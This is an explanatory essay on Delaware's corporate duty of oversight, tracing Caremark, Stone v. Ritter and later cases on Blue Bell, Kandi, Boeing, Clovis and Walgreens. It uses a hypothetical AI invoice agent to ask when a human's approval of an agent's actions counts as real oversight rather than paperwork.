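# What counts as genuine oversight of AI agents: Delaware's duty of oversight and the human who approves

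## Directors' duty of oversight and the human approval of AI actions

The duty of oversight requires directors and officers of Delaware companies to try in good faith to monitor the company's central legal risks and respond to warnings. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Since 1996 the state's courts have worked out, case by case, how to tell whether a board really tried or only produced the paperwork. A similar problem now arises below board level. Businesses let AI agents pay bills, write code and sign contracts, and when something goes wrong they point to a person who approved the action.

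Suppose a medical supplier uses an AI agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads a bill from a doctor, matches it to a consulting contract and proposes a payment of $40,000. An employee in the accounts department sees the proposal and clicks "approve", and the company pays. A year later, prosecutors show that the doctor did no consulting. The company was paying for referrals of patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, and paying for such referrals is a crime.

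The company can produce a log with the employee's name and the time of the click, but the log doesn't show whether she exercised oversight. That depends on whether she saw the contract or only the sum, whether she could have found out if the doctor had done any work, and whether refusing would have stopped the payment or led her manager to ask why the queue was growing. A recorded sign-off is nominal approval if the person lacked the time, information, skill or authority to refuse.

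### AI agents and human review

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions without a human directing each step. A chatbot's answer changes nothing until a person acts on it, and older payment software follows rules that somebody wrote in advance. By contrast, an agent assigned to clear the month's invoices chooses which records to open, which discrepancies to query and whom to pay. It can make a mistake at any of those steps, but the person who reviews its work may see only the last one.

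In human review, a person examines an action that an AI agent has proposed or completed, and has the power to stop, change or reverse it. Companies can arrange this review in three basic ways, and what happens to a bad payment depends on which one they use.

The medical supplier chose approval before each action, in which the agent prepares the payment and waits for a person to approve it. Only this arrangement prevents money from leaving without a human decision, but it takes the most human attention. An employee who faces 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. Under the second arrangement, monitoring with power to stop, the agent pays on its own while a person watches its activity or waits for alerts and can halt it. This saves the $40,000 only if something about the payment looks odd before the transfer goes through. Under the third, audit afterwards, someone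 examines a log of finished payments, or a sample of them. An auditor can't prevent a payment and can only try to get the money back. But an auditor who compares a year of payments may notice that one doctor receives a check every month and never delivers a report, a pattern that no single approval screen would reveal. A company can also combine these arrangements, for example by requiring approval above $10,000 and auditing a sample of everything below.

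The board of directors is far removed from all of these people, and its members will never see the invoice. But they can influence whether there are reviewers, what the reviewers see, and which problems are reported back to the board. Delaware's duty of oversight concerns that kind of influence.

### Care, loyalty and the company's charter

Shareholders own a corporation and elect its directors, who together form the board. The board manages the business or supervises those who do, and it appoints officers, such as the chief executive and chief financial officer, to run the business from day to day. Because directors and officers handle other people's money, Delaware law holds them to two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly, and only gross negligence breaches it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in what they honestly believe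 are the company's interests. Taking a secret profit is the obvious way to breach the duty of loyalty, but the cases below show that it is no longer the only way.

A director who breaches the duty of care often owes no damages. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows a company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, to remove a director's liability to the company or its shareholders for money damages. This protection, called exculpation, cannot cover disloyalty, acts or omissions not in good faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. The charter can exculpate officers too, but not from the company's own claims, including those a shareholder brings on its behalf.

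Delaware's legislature passed the provision in 1986, a year after the state's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale without properly informing themselves. Most other states soon followed, and many companies, perhaps most, amended their charters to use the new protection, according to *Directors' Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (2009).

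*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), the opinion that gave the oversight duty its modern form, offers one reason to forgive carelessness. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they can accept risk in each one. Directors who had to pay personally whenever a judge found their judgment imprudent would choose safer and less profitable projects, and qualified people would be less willing to serve. This reasoning hardly applies to a director who knows that he is neglecting his job, since shareholders gain nothing from protecting him. So where a charter has the clause excusing carelessness, a shareholder who wants damages from directors for poor monitoring must show bad faith, meaning a knowing or conscious disregard of duty.

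### From Caremark to Stone v. Ritter

Delaware law used to require very little oversight from boards. In 1963, the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. The case concerned price-fixing by employees of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers. In 1996, William Allen, then chancellor (head judge) of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, had to decide how much of that rule still applied.

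Caremark, the company in Allen's case, provided home medical treatments through ninety branches and some 7,000 employees. It also paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors referred patients to it. In August 1994 a federal grand jury charged that a Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million between 1986 and 1993 to induce him to distribute a Caremark drug, partly under a consulting agreement for which he did almost no consulting. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors for letting it happen, the two sides settled, and Allen had to decide whether the settlement was fair.

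Caremark also relied on human approval. From September 1992, its regional officers, called Zone Presidents, had to approve every contract with a physician. In 1993 the company also required branch managers to get home office approval for all disbursements under agreements with health care providers. Allen listed the Zone Presidents' approvals among the steps "consistent with an effort to assure compliance", alongside a contracting guide that lawyers tended to review each year and an ethics manual with a hotline. According to the indictment, payments to the Minneapolis doctor continued after the Zone President rule took effect. This does not prove that the approvals were nominal, since nobody tested them. But in the founding case on oversight, Allen gave the board credit for an approval procedure without asking how closely the Zone Presidents read the contracts they approved.

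Allen distinguished two ways in which directors might cause a loss. They might make a bad decision, in which case courts review how they reached it but not whether it was wise. Or they might never consider the matter, because people far below them were making the decisions. The click on the $40,000 payment belongs to the second category, because the employee made a choice that the board never heard about.

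For that second kind, Allen read the 1963 rule narrowly. He held that boards may assume employees are honest but must still have a way of learning what goes on in the company. He gave three reasons. The Delaware Supreme Court had come to take the board's role much more seriously in a run of takeover cases. A board cannot supervise without timely information. And federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 had raised the penalties for corporate crime while rewarding companies that had compliance programs, which no sensible board could ignore. Directors must therefore try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate. Allen left the level of detail to their business judgment and accepted that no system catches everything.

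He then made liability very hard to establish. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires, and he called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. He thought the claims against Caremark's directors were extremely weak. The settlement he approved required no money from them and mainly obliged the company to tighten its rules on payments and set up a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year.

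The opinion was weak authority because Allen was a trial judge approving a settlement that both sides wanted, and he warned that his account of the facts did not deserve the respect due to findings made after a trial. The doctrine became settled law ten years later, when the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), a suit over a bank whose employees had failed to report suspicious transactions.

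In 2006, Randy Holland kept Allen's test for oversight but moved it from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty. Had it stayed under the duty of care, any company with an exculpation clause could have excused its directors from damages for failed oversight. Holland reasoned that directors who consciously disregard a known responsibility are not acting in good faith, and that nobody can be loyal to a company without acting in good faith. He concluded that such a failure breaches the duty of loyalty, and no charter can excuse directors from damages for that breach. Directors could therefore still be liable for damages, but only if they acted in bad faith. Some accounts, including the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, credit this change to Allen's 1996 opinion.

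Holland stated two routes to liability, and later courts have worked from his wording:

- the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls"; or
- they did implement a system or controls but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so prevented themselves from learning of risks or problems that needed their attention.

On either route the shareholder must also show that the directors knew they were not meeting their obligations.

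In the medical supplier's case, the first route may be open if the board let agents pay doctors and arranged for no information about those payments to reach anyone senior. The second may be open if the board set up quarterly reports on the agents' payments and then knowingly stopped reading them. Neither is open if the board read the reports and honestly missed the problem, even if the employee's click turns out to have been worthless. Holland faulted the shareholders in his case for trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith". The Court of Chancery still drew that distinction in August 2026, when it dismissed claims against Boeing's directors over a door plug that blew out of a jet in flight. According to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), even gross negligence would not have been enough.

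### Why most cases end on the complaint

Shareholders nearly always bring Caremark claims as derivative suits, which are lawsuits on the company's behalf. The injury is to the company, so any damages go to it. Because Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company's affairs, including whom it sues, a shareholder must either ask the board to bring the claim and show that it wrongly refused, or explain why asking would have been futile. The usual explanation is that the directors would be the defendants and face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, so they cannot judge the request impartially.

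Under the Court of Chancery's Rule 23.1, the shareholder has to support that explanation with particular facts in the complaint. This happens before any testimony or general exchange of documents, though shareholders can use a separate right to inspect some of the company's records. The judge decides whether the facts in the complaint, taken as true, support an inference that directors knowingly neglected their duty, and dismisses the case if they do not.

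Knowledge is hard to plead because directors rarely record a decision not to look. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2024) finds that courts infer it from signs such as how central the risk was to the business, how closely earlier warnings matched the later harm, and how clear the broken rule was. Judges routinely dismissed these claims for years, but Shapira describes a marked recent change, with courts more willing to examine what boards did and to give shareholders access to internal documents. The Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* made it easier for claims to survive a motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*.

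Claims that survive a motion to dismiss tend to settle, often with insurers' money. The first to reach trial, against Meta's leaders over Facebook users' privacy, settled after one day in July 2025, and the court later approved the $190 million deal. When the case settled, no shareholder had won on a claim of total lack of oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025). The first trial to finish, over a fatal listeria outbreak traced to Blue Bell ice cream, ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as still highly probable, although their testimony about how the company monitored and reported warning signs had surprised the court.

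Anyone who borrows from the doctrine will be relying on judicial opinions about good and bad oversight, most of which rest on allegations and board documents. Delaware judges have seldom had to decide, on evidence, whether a particular system of checks worked.

### Who owes what to whom

Once discovered, the $40,000 payment raises three separate legal questions, which are easy to confuse because each sounds like "who is responsible?"

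Caremark governs whether the directors owe the company damages, and the test is bad faith. The company is the claimant, so any money goes to the company, not to Medicare or the patients.

A company's liability to an injured outsider does not depend on its directors' state of mind. Caremark paid governments and private insurers about $250 million although Allen found essentially no evidence of a sustained failure by its board, and the bank in *Stone* paid $50 million while its directors paid nothing. Under the rule of vicarious liability, American law generally makes an employer pay for wrongs that its workers commit in the course of their jobs, even when the employer itself did nothing wrong. That rule developed around human workers, and its application is less clear when software chose the payment and a human only clicked to approve it. An exculpation clause does not protect the company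 from an outsider's claim, because it covers only what directors and officers owe to the company and its shareholders.

Whether the employee who clicked is personally answerable depends mostly on what she knew and who is complaining. The federal kickback law punishes people who act knowingly and willfully, so she committed no crime under it if she believed the invoice was real. Her employer can discipline her for carelessness without proving bad faith. The Minnesota indictment named two of Caremark's officers along with the company, but Allen did not have to decide what a Zone President owed anyone for approving a bad contract. Delaware's duty of oversight binds directors and officers, and an accounts employee is neither, so anyone who wants to judge her click by the Caremark tests has to explain why they should apply to her.

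## How Delaware courts recognise a monitoring system that exists only on paper

A board can have a committee charter, a safety manual and an auditor's report without actually monitoring a danger. Delaware judges therefore look at who had the job of monitoring, how often they met, what information reached them and what they did with it. Four rulings between 2019 and 2026 illustrate this. In three of them, judges let shareholders sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the electric vehicle company Kandi and the aircraft maker Boeing, although each company had something that resembled oversight. Boeing's directors won the fourth case, over a later accident, largely because of records that the shareholders themselves had collected.

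All four rulings were on motions to dismiss, so the facts below come from complaints and company documents and had not yet been proved at trial.

### Blue Bell: food-safety rules and an uninformed board

Blue Bell made ice cream and almost nothing else, so its most serious risk was contaminated food. In early 2015, listeria bacteria spread from its plants into its products. Eight people fell ill, and three died. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran short of cash, so it accepted an investment that diluted its existing shareholders, one of whom sued.

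On paper, Blue Bell took food safety seriously. It had a sanitation manual for employees and written procedures for customer complaints. An outside laboratory tested for contamination, and an outside auditor examined sanitation. Government inspectors visited regularly and gave management the results, and executives reported to the board on operations. On these facts, the trial judge concluded that the shareholder was challenging how well the controls worked, which Caremark does not allow, and dismissed the suit.

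Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the lower court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Writing for the court, Strine (2019) agreed that judges should not grade a monitoring system's performance, but found no sign of a system at board level. The manual, the laboratory and the inspections kept management informed, but the directors had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring management to bring them safety reports.

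The board's minutes were damaging because they left out food safety problems in the plants at the time. In 2009 federal inspectors had seen condensation dripping into cartons that were waiting for ice cream. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Its laboratory reported presumptive positives from the Oklahoma plant on January 20 and 24, 2014, but the minutes of the January 29 board meeting do not mention them. In September the directors heard that a sanitation audit had gone well, which was their only recorded discussion of food safety before the recall. On February 13, 2015, Texas officials notified the company of listeria in its samples. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. The first recall began four days after that meeting. The directors left the response to management, and in March they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive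 and staff.

So management was passing good news to the board but not bad news. Strine treated this as further evidence that no reporting system existed. If executives decide what directors hear, directors cannot assume there are no problems just because none are reported.

Strine wrote that directors have wide discretion to design monitoring that suits their business, but they must "try" to put in place a reasonable system of monitoring and reporting at board level. This protects a board that tries and fails, but not one that leaves the effort to others. Strine said expressly that the court was not examining effectiveness after the fact. Blue Bell's compliance with food regulations showed, at best, that management was following standard requirements "in a nominal way". Management's general reports on operations weren't enough either. Strine wrote that Caremark would be "a chimera" if they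 were, because executives touch on operations at nearly every board meeting of every company.

The ruling is easiest to apply to a company like Blue Bell, where food safety was clearly a mission-critical risk, meaning a legal or safety risk so central to the business that the board itself must monitor it. The ruling is harder to apply to a conglomerate with dozens of serious legal risks, because it isn't obvious which of them are mission-critical.

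### Kandi: an audit committee that seldom met

Unlike Blue Bell, whose board had no committee for its main risk, Kandi Technologies had an audit committee with a written charter, and the board had designated two of the committee's three members as financial experts. Kandi is a China-based company that sells parts for electric vehicles. Its main risk was in its accounts, especially its related-party transactions, which are deals with insiders, their relatives or their other businesses. The chief executive's son owned one of Kandi's five largest customers, and Kandi recorded sales to it under another name. While auditing the 2010 accounts, the outside auditor found $1.6 million of Kandi's cash in the chief executive's personal bank account but did not tell the audit committee.

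In March 2014 Kandi disclosed that its financial controls were defective and promised to fix them. Three years later it announced that nobody could rely on its accounts from 2014 through most of 2016.

The audit committee met twice in May 2014, for forty-five and forty minutes. Its next meeting was the following March, when the annual report was due, and lasted fifty minutes. It did not meet again for another year, when it met for thirty minutes, again just before an annual report. At that meeting, management described the year's related-party deals as mainly battery sales to a vehicle-leasing business in which the chief executive owned a stake. Fifteen days later, after the annual report had been filed, the committee members signed a document ratifying $42 million of transactions with that business.

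The directors answered that Kandi had internal and external auditors, a chief financial officer, an ethics code and the committee itself. They relied on a 2015 decision in which General Motors shareholders had sued over faulty ignition switches. That claim failed because the GM board regularly reviewed the company's main risks and heard presentations on product safety, so the shareholders could argue only that it should have had a better system.

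In *Hughes v. Hu*, Laster (2020) accepted the General Motors rule but held that it did not cover Kandi, which had only "the trappings of oversight". The charter made the audit committee responsible for reviewing financial reports, internal controls, accounting processes and the outside auditor's work and independence, and for keeping the auditors, management and board in touch with one another. Laster reasoned in part that no committee could do a year's worth of that work in thirty minutes. He also noted that audit committees may rely in good faith on what management tells them, but that this one let management write the policy on related-party deals and decide when to replace the auditor, even after management had shown that it could not report such deals accurately. The auditor the committee kept until 2016 had no other clients.

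Laster asked whether Kandi's committee could have done its work in the time it spent. This was a stricter test of a control than Allen applied in 1996, when he credited the Zone Presidents' approvals.

A federal court in New York had reached a different result on related facts. Investors sued for securities fraud after Kandi's announcement, and the judge dismissed the case in autumn 2019. Federal law required them to plead facts supporting a strong inference of fraudulent intent or something close to it, and the corrections to the accounts had not changed Kandi's net income. Kandi's directors made the same argument about net income to Laster, who replied that the company had plausibly suffered other harm, including the cost of redoing its accounts and defending lawsuits. The two courts were also considering different failings. A director who sincerely believes figures he never tried to check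 may be cleared of deceiving investors but still be exposed to a Caremark claim.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing offers something close to a before-and-after comparison, because the same judge, Morgan Zurn, ruled twice on how its board oversaw aircraft safety.

Two 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight software that relied on a single sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing's board at the time had an audit committee that oversaw "risk". The company ranked its main risks every year, employed internal auditors and ran a Safety Review Board where staff could raise concerns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, had certified the plane. Directors had toured factories and seen slides describing safety as an "enduring value".

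In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Zurn held that the shareholders' suit could proceed. The audit committee's charter did not mention aircraft safety, and the committee never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding. The Safety Review Board consisted of middle managers with no link to the directors, and its cases never reached the directors. Zurn gave the FAA's certification no more weight than Strine had given Blue Bell's compliance with food regulations. Boeing's directors had followed the certification process to learn when the company could start selling planes.

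The response to the first crash was the clearest evidence. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about it a week later, in a half-page email. They first convened on November 23, in an optional telephone call for which there are no minutes. The agenda for the regular December meeting gave five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and five minutes to a list of eight "watch items" that included late deliveries of the plane. In February 2019 the board decided to delay any investigation of its own, and a second plane crashed thirteen days after that decision was recorded.

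The directors received information throughout, including a monthly business summary. But Muilenburg chose when to write and what to include. He wrote mostly about production and bad publicity, and he blamed the pilots and the airline's repair shop. Zurn held that when safety is mission-critical, reports sent at management's discretion do not show that a board has a reporting system.

She also found direct evidence that the directors knew what their oversight lacked. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins emailed the lead director to propose devoting an entire board meeting to quality. In a follow-up, he recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device company, he had opened every board meeting with product quality and safety. The shareholders also alleged that Boeing then set out to convince newspapers that the board had exercised proper oversight, and that it made false claims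 to them about prompt board meetings after the crashes.

Boeing's board began reforms in April 2019, when it spent two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX and created a temporary safety committee. One director was the only board member present at more than half of that committee's eighteen fact-finding sessions. The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August. The shareholders' case ended in a settlement, approved in 2022, that brought Boeing $237.5 million and required it to put at least three directors with relevant expertise on the board and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

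On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The fuselage had arrived from Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems with defective rivets. To reach the rivets, Boeing workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place, and nobody put the bolts back. None of the workers on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the finished work.

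Shareholders sued again, and this time the court dismissed the case (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The table shows what had changed.

| | Before April 2019 | 2022 to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | None with aircraft safety in its charter | Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with relevant expertise; at least 23 meetings from January 2022 to July 2024 |
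| Board agenda | Safety was not a regular item | Safety came up at every meeting |
| Reports | At the chief executive's discretion, mainly on production and publicity | Safety and quality updates at every board meeting, wider safety updates twice a year, and regular reports on risks and incidents |
| Speed of incident reports | No rule | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Employees' concerns | Stopped with middle managers | Confidential reporting program, with regular updates to directors |
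| First steps after an accident | Email after a week; optional call after 25 days | Committee meeting within a day, two more within a week, and a factory visit on day 13 |

This time the shareholders argued that the reports themselves were warnings the directors had ignored, not that Boeing lacked a monitoring system. Ninety-five pages of their complaint recited these reports, which covered inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, debris left inside aircraft, repairs to earlier mistakes, lost tools, retaliation against inspectors and poor records. Zurn thought that calling nearly every report a red flag would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Many of the reports described ordinary business risks. Others had no connection to the missing bolts, or came with management's plan to deal with the problem.

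The board and management appear to have acted on what they learned. In a December 2022 presentation, management rated staffing, quality and suppliers as risks and pushed back its 737 production targets by months. In October 2023, the board authorized a $100 million investment in Spirit to help with the supplier's finances and operations.

The hardest issue for the directors was stamping, which is how Boeing's workers certify that a manufacturing step is complete. The board's committees knew that some workers were stamping incorrectly. During 2022 management looked for causes, introduced new training and simplified the instructions. The directors learned from a 2023 report that the rate of incorrect stamping had stayed steady since 2021 and that these efforts had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw this as a risk that management was working on, not a warning that required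 the board to step in.

A false stamp, like nominal approval, records a check that may not have happened. On Zurn's reasoning, directors can meet their duty even if they know that some sign-offs in their factories are unreliable and receive reports that the remedies have not worked so far. A good argument for that result is that directors who faced personal liability for every problem in their reports would have reason to ask for fewer reports. But that reasoning also means that the reforms protected the directors without the court having to decide whether the reforms had made the factory safer. After the blowout, an FAA audit listed ninety-seven alleged violations, and federal accident investigators described the production mistakes as symptoms of systemic problems.

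The comparison is imperfect because in 2021 the shareholders argued both that the board had no system and that it ignored warnings, while in 2026 they could argue only about warnings and production targets. As with Kandi, the federal and Delaware courts reached different results, but this time the federal securities claims, over what Boeing had told investors about safety, survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024. Zurn distinguished those claims, which concerned statements about oversight, from the ones before her, which concerned the oversight itself.

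### What missing records prove

Shareholders built these complaints from company records obtained through the inspection right in section 220 of the *General Corporation Law*. Delaware judges urge shareholders to use this right before suing, but the process can be slow. The Kandi shareholder asked for records in May 2017, sued for them when the board did not respond, negotiated for most of a year and filed the oversight suit in February 2019.

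Records that a company fails to produce can matter as much as those it hands over. Kandi's shareholder asked for minutes of any board meeting since the end of 2009 that had dealt with certain topics. The company produced some documents and formally agreed that any others either did not exist or were legally privileged. Laster could then infer that an event had not happened if Kandi would normally have had a document recording it but had produced none. The earliest minutes produced dated from May 2014, so he inferred that no earlier meeting had covered those topics. The 2014 minutes mentioned a procedure and a policy for approving related-party deals. Kandi produced neither, so he inferred that they did not exist or did not really restrict anyone.

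Courts can infer that a board never discussed a matter if the papers the company hands over don't mention it, because the company has every incentive to produce papers that help its directors. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) drew clients' attention to Zurn's use of this inference. It puts the risk of a bad record on the side that controls the record, though it can be wrong, since directors also talk informally and some companies keep poor minutes.

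Good records help directors for the same reason. When a complaint relies on company documents, the judge may read them in full to see whether the shareholder has quoted them fairly. Boeing's lawyers relied on this in 2026. When the shareholders quoted a line about a manufacturing problem, Zurn could find in the same report the training, audits and deadlines that accompanied it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), a post by the law firm Weil on the 2021 decision, advised directors to oversee critical safety risks. It added that documenting the effort in a form they can show to shareholders was perhaps even more important for litigation. The advice is sensible, and it points to a weakness in the doctrine, since courts want to distinguish effort from paperwork but have little evidence other than paperwork.

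In 2025 Delaware narrowed that evidence further. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) says judges had gradually allowed shareholders to see emails and text messages. Such informal material was still the exception, according to Morris James's 2026 summary of one of the last rulings under the old law. Companies disliked the trend. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) says inspection demands had come to resemble the document searches of a full lawsuit and often took months to resolve.

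The amendment of March 25, 2025 replaced the open-ended right with a list. Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* includes the following among the items on it:

- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions;
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with those actions;
- three years of annual financial statements and of communications to shareholders generally;
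- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) pointed out that the list does not include informal email. A court may go beyond the list in only two situations. The first, described in Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025), is when the company lacks basic records such as board minutes. The second is when the shareholder shows a "compelling need". Cooley thought this second exception might eventually apply so broadly that the list would no longer be a real limit.

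Most of the evidence in the four cases would probably still be available. Minutes, agendas and board presentations were enough to show that Blue Bell's directors did not discuss listeria and that Kandi's audit committee met for thirty minutes. Collins's emails are an exception, because messages between two directors are not on the list. Without them, Zurn would have had to infer the directors' knowledge from the missing committee, schedule and reports, and she said in 2021 that those facts also supported the inference. The amendment therefore seems to do little to protect a board with no system at all, and to make it harder to prove what individual directors knew. It also weakens the inference from silence, because the absence of emails reveals nothing when a company need not produce them. A company without minutes is worse off than before, because the missing minutes count against its directors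 and also let the court order other records.

Later rulings have not settled how much difference this makes, and a contested case over directors' emails would show more than any of them. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the 2025 legislation in February 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*). The first decision to interpret the new section 220, *Moran v. Unation*, came in December 2025. It addresses the heavier burden of proof on shareholders who want anything beyond the list, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records*. But the company never appeared, so the magistrate accepted all the shareholder's allegations and ruled by default (A&O Shearman, *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220*). The Supreme Court has also divided three to two over how judges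 should evaluate inspection demands, in a ruling that Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions* (2026) describes as a move toward flexibility.

### Five markers of effort

Zurn warned in 2021 that Strine's findings about Blue Bell were not a checklist, and that boards may design their monitoring differently. Still, the same five things carry most of the weight in these cases:

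- a committee or person has responsibility for the particular risk, and not just for "risk" in general;
- the subject comes up on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong;
- information reaches the board without depending on management's discretion;
- the people responsible spend enough time to do what their role requires;
- they respond when they receive bad news.

All five are evidence of effort, but some are much easier to fake. A company can write a charter and a meeting calendar in an afternoon, and Kandi had the charter. Meeting time is harder to fake, but it is better at exposing a sham than at proving real work. Thirty minutes a year is too little for a serious review of complicated accounts, but a committee could also meet twenty-three times without its members listening closely.

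Courts come closest to measuring effectiveness when they examine information and response, because no system can work if bad news never reaches someone who will act on it. Even then, they assess only effort. Managers wrote the reports that Boeing's board received in 2023, just as they had in 2018, but the board now expected safety reports and received them on a schedule, so executives could no longer leave the subject out. Zurn did not ask whether the reports accurately described the factory floor, and, as the stamping reports show, she did not require the response to succeed.

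The medical supplier's board could satisfy all five markers by making a committee responsible for payments to doctors, requiring quarterly reports on what the AI agent paid and to whom, spending an hour on each report and following up on anything odd. A Delaware court would very probably find that the directors had tried to oversee the payments. None of this would show whether the employee who clicked "approve" could recognise a sham consulting contract.

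To learn that, someone would have to test her, for example by putting a few false invoices in her queue and counting how many she stopped. Boeing ran a similar test in its factories, called the Gold Coin program, in which it deliberately left objects inside aircraft to see whether its inspectors would find them. Zurn mentioned the program in a footnote as one of management's efforts to reduce debris. Her decision did not depend on how many of the objects the inspectors found.

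## Ignored warnings, officers' duties and the requirement of bad faith

The second route to Caremark liability applies when directors have a working monitoring system, learn from it that the company is breaking the law, and knowingly fail to act. A shareholder who sues on this basis must show that the warning reached the directors, that it concerned the kind of harm that followed, and that they ignored it in bad faith.

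### Warnings at AmSouth and Clovis

AmSouth, the bank in Holland's opinion in *Stone v. Ritter*, had about 600 branches. In August 2000 a lawyer and an investment adviser asked a branch in Tennessee to hold accounts for people investing in overseas medical clinics. The venture was a Ponzi scheme, and it collapsed in March 2002 when the investors stopped receiving their monthly interest. At least one AmSouth employee had suspected something illegal in 2000, but the bank did not file the required suspicious activity reports in time, which led to its $50 million in penalties. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, concluded that the bank's program against money laundering "lacked adequate board and management oversight". AmSouth neither admitted nor denied this finding.

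The shareholders lost anyway. They conceded that no red flags had reached the directors, so they could argue only that the board had set up no system at all. But their complaint relied on a report by the consultant KPMG, from an independent study of the bank's program that regulators had ordered. KPMG described a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of nineteen people, a head of security who had spent 29 years in the Secret Service, and quarterly reviews by the board's audit committee. KPMG also found that parts of the program complied poorly with the law, and neither side disputed that weak controls had led to the penalties. Holland judged the directors by their effort to set up a reasonable system, and held that employees' failure to report problems through it did not make the directors personally liable.

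Clovis Oncology's directors allegedly had the kind of information that AmSouth's directors lacked. Clovis was developing a lung cancer drug, Roci, and measured its success by the share of patients whose tumors shrank. The trial's rules required a scan to confirm the shrinkage. OpenCasebook's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2024) explains that the company reported unconfirmed results, which it knew the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not accept, because it wanted to beat a rival drug to market. *Directors May Face Oversight Liability* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that shareholders claimed Clovis lost $1 billion in value once investors learned of the problem.

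Joseph Slights, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, let the oversight claim proceed in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019). He found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board consciously disregarded red flags about the clinical trial and went along with the publication of inflated results (Nelson, 2019). He dismissed separate claims over insider share sales and unjust enrichment. He also noted that the shareholders, who still had to prove their claim, might have trouble connecting the failure of oversight to the company's loss.

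The suspicion at AmSouth was a warning in the ordinary sense, but it never reached anyone who owed the duty of oversight. The same could easily happen at the medical supplier. If the accounts employee types "who is this doctor?" into the payment log and then clicks "approve", the company has a written warning that its directors know nothing about.

### Which warnings count

Zurn's second Boeing ruling, from August 2026, shows how much directors must know about a warning before a court will treat it as a red flag. In 2022 and 2023, the directors learned from compliance reports that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders argued that some of these concerned missing records of parts workers had removed, one of the failings behind the door plug accident. Zurn rejected the argument because the complaint did not show that the directors knew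 what the FAA's notices were about.

That standard is hard to meet. A careful director who reads that a regulator has opened formal cases would ask what they are about. But failing to ask is carelessness rather than bad faith unless the director deliberately avoided the answer, and a shareholder can rarely prove that from board papers.

A warning must also resemble the later harm. Knowledge of one kind of lawbreaking does not count as knowledge of another. This rule especially protects the boards of large companies, which hear about violations all the time. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *2024 Caremark Developments*, describe a case about automated decisions in which the rule helped the pharmacy chain Walgreens. The company had allegedly programmed its software to dispense insulin pens in full boxes of five even when a patient's prescription called for fewer, and then overbilled for them.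 Shareholders pointed to other violations at Walgreens, but the judge held that these had not put the directors on notice of the problem with the pens.

The case also depended on how the directors responded once they learned about the pens. They heard of the problem in January 2017, after a whistleblower had sued and the Department of Justice had opened an investigation. The audit committee discussed the investigation at six meetings between April and October, and the full board received an update the day after each one. Walgreens changed the software's default setting in April 2018 and later agreed to a $209.2 million settlement. The shareholders complained that the board had acted too late and done too little. The judge dismissed the suit in February 2024, reasoning that such a complaint concedes that the board did respond, which is incompatible with bad faith. By that reasoning, the directors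 did not breach their duty even though a known fault stayed in the software for about fifteen months.

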